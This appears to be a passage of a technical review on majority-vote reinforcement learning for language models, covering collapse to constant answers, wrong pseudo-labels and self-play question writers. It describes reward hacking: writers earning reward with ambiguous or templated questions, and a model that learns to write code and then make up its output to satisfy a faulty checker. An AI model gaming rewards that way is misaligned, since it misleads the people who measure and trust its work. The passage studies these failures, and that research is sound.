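The three smallest settings were each run with three random seeds. Training on 32 problems never led to collapse, while training on 512 always did. The model went through the 32 problems 600 times without collapsing, so repetition alone is not the cause. With 32 problems, the majority-vote reward quickly approached 1 while the gold reward stayed high.

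He and colleagues also trained the model on a real test, the 40 problems of AMC 2023. Accuracy on those problems rose and then levelled off, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved. When they trained on all of DAPO with the same batch size, accuracy rose and then fell, as usual.

The boundary between 128 and 512 problems doesn't hold for other models and problems. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method of Zuo and colleagues to MATH-500 with five instruction-tuned models. They trained for 40 passes with 32 problems per step, or about 625 steps, nearly the same number as in the run on 512 DAPO problems. All five models gained accuracy, by between 4.7 and 17.1 points.

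MATH-500 is easier than DAPO, which may explain why the results differ. Shafayat and colleagues likewise saw no collapse on the easiest third of DAPO. But Wang and colleagues also used different models from He and colleagues, and 32 votes per problem instead of eight.

### Separate answers or a general rule

He and colleagues propose a hypothesis they call localized overfitting. With 32 problems, small changes to the parameters can tie each answer to its own problem without affecting the rest of the model's behaviour. Training on thousands of problems has to change how the model answers in general, and a simple rule such as boxing 1 covers them all.

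Shafayat and colleagues add that a small set soon becomes unanimous and stops producing updates. When He and colleagues trained on single problems, each step closed about a tenth of the gap to unanimity. At that rate, an answer that starts with 40% of the responses would take roughly 39 steps on its problem to reach 99%. With 32 problems per step, this would take 39 steps for a set of 32 and 156 for a set of 128. A set of 512 would need 624 steps, slightly more than the run lasted.

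The true rate is probably slower, because many problems share each update. But larger sets still need proportionally longer to settle, and until they do, updates on one problem can change the answers to others.

Neither explanation requires a constant supply of new problems. The model was trained on each of the 512 DAPO problems about 37 times, so it had plenty of chances to learn a separate answer to each, as did the science model that ended up boxing 0.

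To test their hypothesis, He and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the starting model on the training problems. After 600 steps it was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This is weak evidence, because it doesn't show how much behaviour changed on other inputs, and a collapsed model would have diverged further from the starting model whatever caused the collapse.

The figure of 0.057 nats makes sense only as an average per token, although the paper's formula is for a whole response. Making an answer unanimous requires a change of 0.5 nats per response even if it began with 60% of the probability, and agreement on DAPO started lower than that. Over a 1,000-token response, 0.057 nats per token adds up to 57 nats, so even the stable model had changed a good deal. The models trained on small sets kept their accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which is better evidence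 that the change was local.

### Thirty-two problems with wrong votes

Training on a small set can be safe even when the majority votes are wrong. He and colleagues trained on 32 problems with wrong majority answers, and accuracy still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. To choose them, they sampled 64 responses to each DAPO problem and kept the problems where a wrong answer won more than 40% of the vote. The votes during training used only eight responses, so at a few early steps one or two of the 32 pseudo-labels were right.

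The model can't have improved by learning correct answers to the training problems. He et al. suggest that training also makes a model's most common responses to other problems more frequent, which helps where those responses tend to be right.

They base this on a smaller experiment that rewarded confidence instead of agreement. They trained the model separately on six MATH-500 problems for which the best-rewarded response was mostly wrong, and the model's answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. However, training directly on those two problems had also corrected their answers. These answers were probably close to changing already, which makes the two problems an easy test of how far the benefit spreads.

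### Full agreement and zero accuracy on AIME 2025

Wang and colleagues report a seemingly opposite result. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 for 240 passes. The average share of the majority answer approached 1, the pseudo-labels stayed almost entirely wrong, and the model's accuracy fell to zero. This model collapsed on AIME 2025 with all four training methods they compared, including their own.

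Its accuracy was too low to fall much. The table shows how the five models did on AIME 2025 with the method of Zuo and colleagues.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.3% | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.8% | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 8.0% | 15.2% |

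An accuracy of 0.8% means about eight correct responses out of 960, so the correct answer won the majority vote on very few problems, if any. A model that learns to always give the wrong majority answers scores zero. On AIME 2024, the same model went from 2.9% to 3.3%, the score for always getting exactly one problem right. Wang and colleagues don't count this as a collapse, though it may differ from one by only a single problem.

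More votes would not have helped. Wang and colleagues distinguish majority votes that are wrong because of unlucky sampling from those that are wrong because the model prefers a wrong answer. If there are only two possible answers and the correct one has probability p, the chance that the majority of m votes differs from the model's preferred answer is at most exp(−2m(p − ½)²). Increasing m reduces this chance, but when the preferred answer is wrong, that makes a wrong pseudo-label more likely.

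In this run, as in the one by He and colleagues with wrong votes, nearly all the pseudo-labels were wrong and agreement on the training problems approached 100%. He and colleagues reported an improvement because they tested the model on other problems. Wang and colleagues report accuracy for this run only on the 30 training problems, where agreement on wrong answers necessarily gives a score near zero. The model might have done as well as before, or better, on a different test.

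The run doesn't show whether the model ended up giving the same answer to every problem. Wang and colleagues measured agreement within each problem, so the curves would look the same whether the model gave a different wrong answer to each of the 30 problems or one answer to all of them. Different wrong answers are the simpler explanation, because the wrong votes at the start are enough to explain the result.

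### Correct answers that lose their majority

A correct answer can also start with many votes and lose them. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) trained three models with the method of Zuo and colleagues. For each problem, they compared the share of correct responses early in training with the share at the end.

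They class a problem as degraded if it started with at least 50% correct responses and lost more than 20 percentage points, and as learned if it started below 15% and ended at 50% or higher. By these definitions, 21.6% of problems were degraded and 0.7% were learned. The definitions explain part of this gap, since a problem that improves from 30% to 90% doesn't count as learned.

The clearest example is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500. Among problems that degraded or that the model never solved, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time at first, but almost never in the last third of training. Lin and colleagues call the period in which the correct answer can still win the extinction window. They track it without gold answers by using the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. The flip rate rises early and then drops as the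 votes settle.

They attribute the losses to competition within each problem, where a plausible wrong answer wins some votes and each win makes the correct answer rarer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes checking votes with an external tool, describes the same cycle. But this competition can't fully explain the degraded cases. If well over half the responses to a problem gave the correct answer, that answer would win nearly every vote among 64 responses, so training on that problem alone would strengthen it. Updates from other problems must have weakened it first.

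The extent of the damage is uncertain because the published figures conflict. Lin and colleagues classify 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems as degraded for the Llama model, with an average loss of 63 points, yet they report that its overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. They argue that the overall score hides the damage. But after a 63-point loss, the model's average accuracy on the degraded problems could be at most 37%, which would contribute 20 points to the overall score. The problems it never solved, 36.4% of the set, could add about 5 points, and the rest could add 10. The total is 35%, far below the reported 52.1%. The two sets of figures may come from different points in training.

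Their modified method, TTRL-Guard, reduces rewards while a problem's majority answer keeps changing, gives a small reward to minority answers with enough votes, and often skips problems whose disputed votes have settled. With the same model and test, it cut the share of problems that got worse, including milder declines, from 60.2% to 28.0%. Overall accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 52.1% for the original method.

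Lin and colleagues describe a wrong consensus on each problem and do not report a constant answer, but they give no count of answers across problems. The 52.1% accuracy would rule out a constant answer if it were the final model's. The breakdown by problem is compatible with one, since only 3% of the problems ended as reliably correct or learned, and a model that always boxed the same small number might get about that many right.

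### A fall to chance on multiple-choice questions

Wang and colleagues' results on a larger test are a stronger hint of a constant answer. The test was the 1,351 mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice set with up to ten options per question. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score fell from 39.5% to 10.9% with the method of Zuo and colleagues, and to 10.8% with Co-Reward, a variant that also takes votes on a rephrased version of each question. A model that always chose the same letter would score about 10%.

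Wrong majorities at the start explain the fall on AIME 2025, but not this one. The untrained model was right often enough that its majority answer must have been correct on many questions, and those answers later changed. The model would also score about 10% if it settled on an arbitrary letter for each question, and Wang and colleagues don't report which letters it chose.

The length of the run, as well as the number of questions, could also explain the difference. At 80 passes, the run lasted about 3,400 steps, more than five times as long as the one on MATH-500. The outcome also depended on the model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct collapsed on the same questions, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 72.4% to 76.1%.

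## Self-play: when the model also writes the questions

The collapses described so far all happened on fixed sets of questions. In self-play, one copy of a model (the writer) produces the questions and another (the solver) trains on them with the majority-vote reward. The writer also learns by reinforcement learning, so it needs its own reward, which creates a new way to exploit the system.

If the writer received more reward when the solver's answers agreed, it could generate "What is 1 + 0?" every time. It could also generate varied questions whose answer is always 1. A solver that always answers 1 would then receive the full reward and be right every time, so even comparing its answers with gold answers would not reveal the problem.

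Two systems from August 2025, R-Zero and Self-Questioning Language Models, avoid this by rewarding the question writer when the solver's answers partly disagree, though answers can disagree for reasons other than the question's difficulty.

### R-Zero's reward, penalty and filter

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts the writer and the solver from the same base model and trains them in alternation. In each round, the writer trains for five steps while the solver stays fixed. The writer then produces 8,000 questions, and the solver trains for 15 steps on those that pass a filter.

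The solver answers each question ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the writer gets a reward of 1 − 2|p − ½|, which is 1 when half the answers match and 0 when all of them do. The paper justifies this target with a theoretical result that a solver can learn most from questions it gets right half the time. But p measures how often the solver agrees with itself, which can be half the time even when all its answers are wrong.

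Three more rules apply:

- **Format.** A question without the required opening and closing tags earns 0.
- **Repetition penalty.** A program compares the wording of the questions in a batch using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, and groups similar ones into clusters. Each question loses the share of the batch that its cluster makes up. In a batch of 128, a unique question loses 0.008, while a question that the writer repeats throughout the batch loses 1 and earns nothing.
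- **Filter.** A question enters the solver's training set only if the most common answer appears three to seven times out of ten. The upper limit excludes easy questions. The lower limit excludes many ambiguous questions and unreliable labels.

The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label and stays fixed for the round. This removes most of the reward for answering 1 to everything, as did the frozen labels that Shafayat and colleagues tested. If the solver did so anyway, its answers to each new question in the next round would all agree. The writer would then get no reward, the filter would reject every question, and training would stall without fixing the solver.

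### The rule in Self-Questioning Language Models

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model as both question writer and solver, with a different prompt for each role. The solver answers each arithmetic or algebra question four times. The writer receives a reward of 0 if all four answers agree (too easy) or all four differ (too hard), and 1 otherwise.

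This system has no repetition penalty or filter. The prompts ask for unpredictable numbers or diverse problems, and the solver's progress also limits repetition, because the writer gets no reward for a question once the solver always answers it the same way. In R-Zero, the solver stays fixed while the writer trains, so a question that brings the writer a reward continues to do so until the writer's phase ends.

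### What different questions earn

The table gives the writer's reward for five kinds of question, before R-Zero's repetition penalty. The third column shows a hypothetical reward equal to the share of answers that agree.

| Question | Most common answer, of 10 | Reward for agreement | R-Zero | Most common answer, of 4 | Self-Questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial: 1 + 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
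| Suitable: a problem the solver gets right half the time | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Unanswerable, with scattered guesses | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Unanswerable, but the solver always says 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Ambiguous: 6 ÷ 2(1 + 2), read as 9 or 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Both rules remove the reward for trivial questions. R-Zero still gives a reward of 0.2 to questions that draw scattered guesses, but its filter keeps those questions out of the solver's training set.

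The two methods differ more on questions that are almost trivial. If the solver gives the same answer 90% of the time, the writer in Self-Questioning Language Models has a 34% chance of getting the full reward, because one of the four answers may differ. In R-Zero, the same question gets an average reward of about 0.2, and the filter rejects it 93% of the time.

Neither rule separates ambiguous questions from suitable ones. If the solver chooses between two readings at random, the question gets an average reward of 0.75 in R-Zero and passes the filter 89% of the time. In Self-Questioning Language Models, its average reward is 0.875. A question that asks the solver to guess one of three colours would get even more under the same rule, about 0.96, because four guesses among three colours can't all differ and are rarely all the same.

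*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, similarly objects that the reward measures how confused the solver is rather than whether it would learn anything useful from a question.

Both rules also allow a writer to ask only questions whose answer is 1, as long as the solver finds them hard enough. R-Zero's penalty compares the wording of questions, not their answers. The penalty is also small when the writer uses a moderate number of templates. If ten templates share a batch equally, each question loses only 0.1. Because GRPO compares rewards within a group, a deduction that is the same for every question does not affect the update.

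For programming, Chen and colleagues replace the vote with five tests that the writer supplies, and the writer earns a reward of 1 if the solver's program passes some but not all of them. The writer could exploit this too, because if one of the five tests is wrong, a correct program passes only four and the writer earns the full reward.

Other designs do not reward disagreement. He et al. describe SeRL, which filters the writer's questions but does not reward the writer directly, and CPMobius, which rewards the writer based on changes in the solver's performance.

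### R-Zero over four rounds

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base over four rounds. The scores are averages over seven mathematics tests. GPT-4o graded the pseudo-labels on 200 questions per round, and Gemini graded them in a separate check. The last two columns come from a version in which one model plays both roles.

| Round | Score | Labels correct (GPT-4o) | Labels correct (Gemini) | Score, one model | Labels correct, one model |
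|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | | | 42.6 | |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | Not given | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. According to the project page for *R-Zero*, questions from an untrained writer would have raised the score to 44.4, so training the writer added 3.7 points in that round. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 49.2 to 53.4 in the first round and reached 54.7 in the third.

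The score fell only slightly in the fourth round and stayed well above its starting point, which rules out a constant answer. Smaller models peaked earlier. The 0.6-billion-parameter model did best after one round, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model levelled off after two, fell by about two points and then recovered about half of the loss.

The label accuracies are rough, since the two graders differ by 8 to 14 points in the same round, and ambiguous questions have no correct answer for a grader to give. Some decline is still to be expected, because the question writer gets the highest reward when only half the answers agree, and the filter removes the questions with the most decisive votes. R-Zero therefore trains on questions whose majority answer is less likely to be right.

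Huang, Yu and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the later decline. The smallest model began to get worse when about 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving with 49% right. They suggest that training only on self-generated data may reduce variety or amplify the model's biases. Rahman and colleagues' results with wrong labels also support their doubt about wrong labels as the main cause.

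Removing the repetition penalty lowered the third-round score from 49.1 to 45.8, and removing the filter lowered it to 47.4. Both precautions helped, but the scores don't show which kinds of bad questions they kept out.

### Short runs on arithmetic and algebra

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 100 steps. Its accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. Training with only a reward for correct formatting raised accuracy to 82.6% and 55.3%, so formatting could explain about 70% of the gain on equations but only about a fifth of the gain on multiplication.

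Training the writer mattered less than training the solver. The model still reached 93.4% accuracy on multiplication and 56.3% on equations when the writer was not trained. Chen and colleagues report the best accuracy reached during each run, which would hide a later decline.

The paper prints three arithmetic questions to show that the question-writing model learned to pose harder problems. The first is 563 + 247 − 189. The last, from step 20, is 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which equals about 235.69. The solver rounded 384 ÷ 104 down to 3 and answered 235. Other attempts could reasonably give 235.69 or 236, since the question doesn't specify how to round. The writer may therefore have earned its reward partly by writing unclear questions, not only harder ones.

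Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no safeguard to ensure that questions are reasonable or relevant.

### Recycled and reworded questions

Neither original paper reports that the writer turned to trivial questions, the failure both rules were designed to prevent. Later studies of R-Zero found that the writer repeated itself in ways its penalty missed.

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that the repetition penalty fell during training while questions became more alike, both within a round and across rounds. The penalty covers only one batch, so the writer can reuse questions from earlier rounds. It also misses questions that need the same method but use different words, such as a puzzle about chickens and rabbits rewritten with cars and wheels.

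As a remedy, they translate each question into a short program and compare it with programs from the current batch and earlier rounds. They also mix old questions into the solver's training. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the mathematics score reached 50.7 after three rounds, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero, and rose to 52.6 after five.

In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) ran a version of R-Zero for five rounds and found that the question-writing model settled on a few templates between the first and second rounds. Standard measures of repeated wording did not detect the change. After five rounds, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 39.4% on six mathematics tests, barely above its initial 38.9%.

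Blocking a random quarter of the writer's vocabulary in each batch raised the larger model's final average to 43.8% but lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's average from 38.3% to 36.5%. These results concern the writer more than the vote, because Dineen and colleagues rewarded the solver for matching the writer's stated answer.

A third approach gives the question-writing model human examples to imitate. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, show it up to five examples at a time and also train the solver on human-labelled questions. With about 11,600 examples, their smaller model averaged 50.7 over nine tests, compared with 48.2 using R-Zero, but they gave up the aim of training without human data.

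### Programs with no single output

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that ambiguous questions can ruin training. In its experiments, the writer produces short Python programs, and the solver predicts what each will print. Normally, a filter runs every program twice and admits it only if it works and gives the same output both times.

For each answer, the solver's reward is the share of its 16 answers that agree with it. The writer's reward is higher when fewer of the solver's answers match a reference output, with no penalty for impossible questions. In one version, the writer supplies the reference output, so it can get the full reward by supplying a wrong one.

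Accuracy rose from about 14% to 67% with the filter but fell below 1% without it, while the solver's answers became almost unanimous within about 200 steps. Pu and colleagues found that the writer produced programs whose output varied with random ordering, how decimals were displayed, or side effects. Accuracy fell below 1% even when the solver was rewarded for matching the actual output, because such programs have no single correct output.

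Ambiguity was not the only cause. In a simple artificial language where every valid program has exactly one output, removing the filter still lowered accuracy from about 53% to between 18% and 38% for solvers rewarded for agreement, while solvers rewarded for the true output stayed near 53%.

A filter that admitted a fifth of the failed programs did little harm to accuracy on the Python task, which was still 65%. When the filter admitted two fifths, accuracy fell to 0.4%.

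Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough for stability, whatever the reward. The collapses on DAPO, whose competition problems have definite answers, show that this can't hold in general. The filtered runs were also short. Their 700 steps, at eight questions per step, covered at most 5,600 questions, fewer than the model trained on competition problems had seen when its accuracy peaked. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the writer's new questions qualified for the training pool, so the solver mostly repeated old ones.

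### Convoluted questions with a reliable checker

A writer can produce poor questions even when the solver can't earn a reward for a wrong answer. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The writer earned a higher reward for theorems the solver could prove only occasionally.

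Over a long run, more than 80% of the writer's theorems came to have conclusions made of statements joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original problems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver could prove more of these theorems, but they helped it less with the original problems.

Bailey and colleagues prevented this by having a fixed copy of the model score each theorem for clarity and relevance to an unsolved problem. They estimate that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the original problems with this scoring and 65.5% without it. The 1.6-point difference is only slightly larger than the 1.1-point uncertainty they give for such estimates, and both versions did substantially better than training without self-play.

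## Why wrong votes cancel at first, and what could stop them cancelling

Most of the collapses came after a period of real improvement, even though many of the pseudo-labels were wrong from the start. Wilson and colleagues' explanation is that, across a batch, wrong labels on different prompts push the parameters in different directions, and most of these pushes cancel. The cancelling depends on the errors having no shared direction, and they would have one if the model gave the same answer to every prompt.

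### One update, many prompts

The update from a batch of B prompts is the sum G = g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B, where each g is the gradient from one prompt's rollouts. The whole sum changes the model's output on each prompt.

Wilson and colleagues measured how much of that change comes from the prompt's own gradient. The share was between 0.09% and 0.38% for two Qwen3 models with 64 to 128 prompts per batch, and 0.83% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 64. A step along a prompt's own gradient changed its output less than twice as much as a step along another prompt's gradient, so the other prompts in the batch easily outweigh it.

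A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own prompt. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 of the analysed prompts had a wrong majority answer. The update from the whole batch still raised the expected gold reward on 82% of those 76.

Majority-vote training can also correct majority answers on problems outside the training set. Among the hardest MATH-500 problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After 20 steps, 13 of these (20%) had a correct one, whereas resampling the same model corrected only 7% of wrong majorities. A theory that treats each prompt separately cannot explain this improvement.

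The averaging works less well in small batches. With eight prompts, a prompt's own share of the change ranged from 3% to 30%, depending on the model. This may help explain why He and colleagues saw collapse within 20 steps when they made a separate update for every prompt.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

To compare the vote with gold rewards, Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into two parts:

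G_vote = (1 − β) G_gold + E⊥

The first part points in the same direction as the gold update. Its coefficient β is the shrinkage, the fraction of the gold update that is missing from the vote's update. Like a lower learning rate, shrinkage changes the length of the step but not its direction. The remainder, E⊥, is at right angles to the gold update. Its length divided by that of the gold update is the misdirection, R⊥.

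Their Proposition 2 gives the size of the misdirection:

R⊥² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

- **ε** is the fraction of prompts with a wrong majority answer.
- **s_e and s_g** are the typical lengths of one prompt's error and one prompt's gold gradient.
- **ρ_e and ρ_g** measure how well errors on different prompts line up with each other, and how well gold gradients do. A value of 0 means no common direction, and 1 means that all the vectors are identical.

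If ρ_e is 0, the errors add up like the steps of a random walk, so their sum grows with the square root of the batch size. The gold gradients share a direction, so their sum eventually grows in proportion to the batch size. The misdirection therefore shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong. If ρ_e is positive, the sum of the errors also grows in proportion to the batch size, and R⊥ never falls below ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g).

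The table shows an example in which half the majority answers are wrong, s_e equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to the value measured on prompts with a correct majority.

| Prompts per batch | Misdirection, ρ_e = 0 | Misdirection, ρ_e = 0.005 | Misdirection, ρ_e = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

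In a batch of 16 prompts, shared and unshared errors look almost the same. The difference shows only in large batches, or over many steps if the errors keep pointing in the same direction.

### Comparing vote updates with gold updates

Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every response, so they could compute the update that any reward would have produced from the same responses. They compared updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

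Even two gold updates from different prompts do not have a cosine of 1, because much of each gradient is specific to its prompt. The test is therefore whether vote updates align with gold updates as closely as gold updates align with each other. It uses three cosines between two halves of the prompts: vote with gold (X), gold with gold (Y) and vote with vote (Z). The ratio X/√(YZ) removes the noise from the choice of prompts. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it is 0.360/√(0.371 × 0.352), or about 1.

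| Model before training | Gold with gold | Vote with gold | Noise-corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

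An estimated cosine can exceed 1, although a true cosine cannot. On all five models, the vote and gold updates point in the same direction, within the precision of the data. The intervals still allow some shared errors. At a cosine of 0.965, the lower limit for Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote update would have a lasting component off the gold direction about a quarter as large as its component along it.

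Direct measurement also showed that the errors had almost no shared direction across prompts. On prompts where Qwen3-4B-Base had a wrong majority, the average cosine between the errors of different prompts was 0.0002, no higher than for random rewards. The gold gradients on those prompts had an average cosine of 0.0066.

Part of the direction that the gold gradients share probably pushes the model to finish its response. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the update from a reward for length alone had a cosine of −0.415 with the gold update, so the gold update favours shorter responses. Training on the majority vote pushes the model the same way, even when the winning answer is wrong.

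### Errors that follow a rule

To separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their structure, Wilson and colleagues corrupted gold rewards on the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base responses in two ways. First, they flipped some rewards at random between 0 and 1. Then they flipped about the same share based on response length, giving 0 to the longest correct responses and 1 to the shortest incorrect ones.

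| Reward | Rewards that differ from gold | Noise-corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Random flips | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| Flips by length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Flips by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Flips by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |

Random flips left the direction of the update intact, while flipping 20% of the rewards by length removed most of its agreement with the gold update. At 31%, the update pointed slightly away from the gold update. Random flips preserve the expected direction because, if each reward has a probability ε of being flipped, the expected advantage is (1 − 2ε) times the gold advantage. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random therefore shortens the expected update to 60% of its length.

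In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of random and systematic errors over whole training runs. They trained models on arithmetic problems and added errors to the program that checked the answers. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. The effect of a systematic error depended on what it rewarded. When the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off early. When it accepted any response containing "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the model learned to write code and then make up its output.

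Egashira and colleagues used three-word phrases as triggers and found that two properties decided the result: how common the phrase was before training, and whether responses containing it tended to be right. Common phrases that went with wrong answers caused collapse, while rare ones gradually disappeared. The initial error rate was a poor predictor of the result. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct responses, but this only delayed learning.

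Unshared errors can still do harm in some settings. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that models trained on truly incorrect answer keys did 8–10% worse on mathematics than models trained on correct ones. They traced earlier, more favourable results to correct answers left among the supposedly wrong labels. The cancelling argument holds only if the update pushes the model strongly enough towards correct answers, and an answer key with no correct answers may not provide that push.

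### How a default answer could win on hard prompts

Wilson and colleagues did not study collapse, so applying their result to constant answers is an inference. Rewarding the same answer on every prompt is an error that follows a rule, like the flips by length. Rewarding 1 on both the restaurant bill and a sum of cubes makes the same token more probable in the same place, just inside the box, so the two gradients are likely to point partly in the same direction, whereas rewarding 96 on the bill and 4046 on the sum makes different tokens more probable in different contexts.

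Training can come to favor the answer 1 without anyone choosing it. Suppose each of 32 rollouts for a hard prompt has a 5% chance of ending in 1, perhaps because the model falls back on a small number when its reasoning fails. If the other answers are so scattered that three votes are enough to win, 1 wins on 21% of such prompts. The other winning answers differ from prompt to prompt, so their effects mostly cancel.

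Easy prompts push the other way, as in the earlier comparison of easy and hard DAPO problems. A rough calculation shows how the two effects might balance:

1. On the hard prompts just described, the advantages of the rollouts ending in 1 add up to about +0.58 per prompt. This includes the prompts where 1 gets one or two votes and loses to an answer with three.
2. On an easy prompt, suppose that 28 of the 32 rollouts give the right answer and 1 appears once in a hundred rollouts. The corresponding total is −0.28.
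3. If these effects carried over equally between prompts, 1 would become more common once hard prompts made up more than about a third of the training set.

The exact fraction depends on the invented probabilities, but the calculation shows why a few hard prompts might do no harm while many could start a collapse. The default answer would then spread faster. If the probability of ending in 1 on a hard prompt rose from 5% to 10%, 1 would get at least three votes on 63% of hard prompts instead of 21%. Under a vote, a default earns more reward as it becomes more common. This is the main difference from the checker of Egashira and colleagues, which rewarded a fixed pattern.

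GRPO gives these narrow wins more weight. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that dividing by the group's standard deviation produces large positive advantages when few rollouts agree. When the winning answer gets three votes out of 32, the division raises each winning rollout's advantage from +0.91 to +3.1. It also raises the prompt's total positive advantage from 34% to 58% of the total for a prompt on which the vote splits evenly.

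### Which answers win when the vote is wrong

One could easily test this inference by listing the wrong answers that win votes throughout a run and checking whether a few become more frequent. Wilson and colleagues do not provide such a list, though they plan to release the text of every response in their analyses.

The closest evidence comes from *Don't Peek at the Answer* by Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems and counted the different final answers in each batch. As accuracy collapsed, that number dropped quickly, until all the answers in a batch were the same, and then the same answer filled successive batches. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base that answer was 1, which is correct for only about 2.4% of the problems. After analysing individual rollouts, they conclude that bias in the current policy explains the failure better than independent random errors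 do.

Ye and colleagues also measured where the model changed. During majority-vote training, the KL divergence rose sharply on the final-answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning tokens. When they excluded the answer tokens from the update, training remained stable. This is consistent with a shared error in the boxed answer, but it does not show how the answer 1 first gained its lead.

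Such a lead is most likely on hard prompts. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty. *RESTRAIN* (2025) examined a Qwen3-4B-Base model after 510 steps of training on DAPO with modified rewards. As the number of votes for the most common answer fell, the probability that it was correct fell almost in proportion. When it had very few votes, usually none of the responses was correct, but majority voting still rewards the most common answer in such cases.

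In multiple-choice experiments, training on one question can change which answer wins on another. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, the initially most probable answer won on 68% of questions when 64 questions shared parameters, compared with a predicted 83% without sharing. Questions that settled early kept pushing the others towards their own winning letters. A simulation based on the untrained model's gradients predicted which letters would gain overall, with a correlation of 0.97. However, the model answered each question with a single letter, without reasoning first.

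*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) links this kind of coupling directly to collapse, using a mathematical toy model and a small Transformer. It distinguishes a shared coupling, which pushes all problems towards the same output and drives collapse, from a coupling aligned with the model's predictions, which protects against it. In the toy model, the predicted amplification grows with the number of problems. This is consistent with the experiments by He and colleagues, where training on very small sets remained stable. However, the Transformer was small and its task simple, so the results may not carry over to language models solving competition problems.

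### What the short runs leave open

Wilson and colleagues left out of their main comparison many of the prompts where a default answer would be most likely to win the vote. If all 16 responses to a prompt receive the same gold reward, there is no gold gradient to compare with, so they used only 164 of the first 256 prompts. Most of the other 92 were presumably too hard for any response to be right.

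When the comparison was repeated with all 256 prompts, the noise-corrected cosine was still 0.985 (interval 0.940 to 1.073), but the misdirection within the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The hard prompts therefore added a lot to the update without giving it a clear new direction. This is evidence against a strong default answer before training begins. If a default answer causes collapse, it must gain most of its influence during training.

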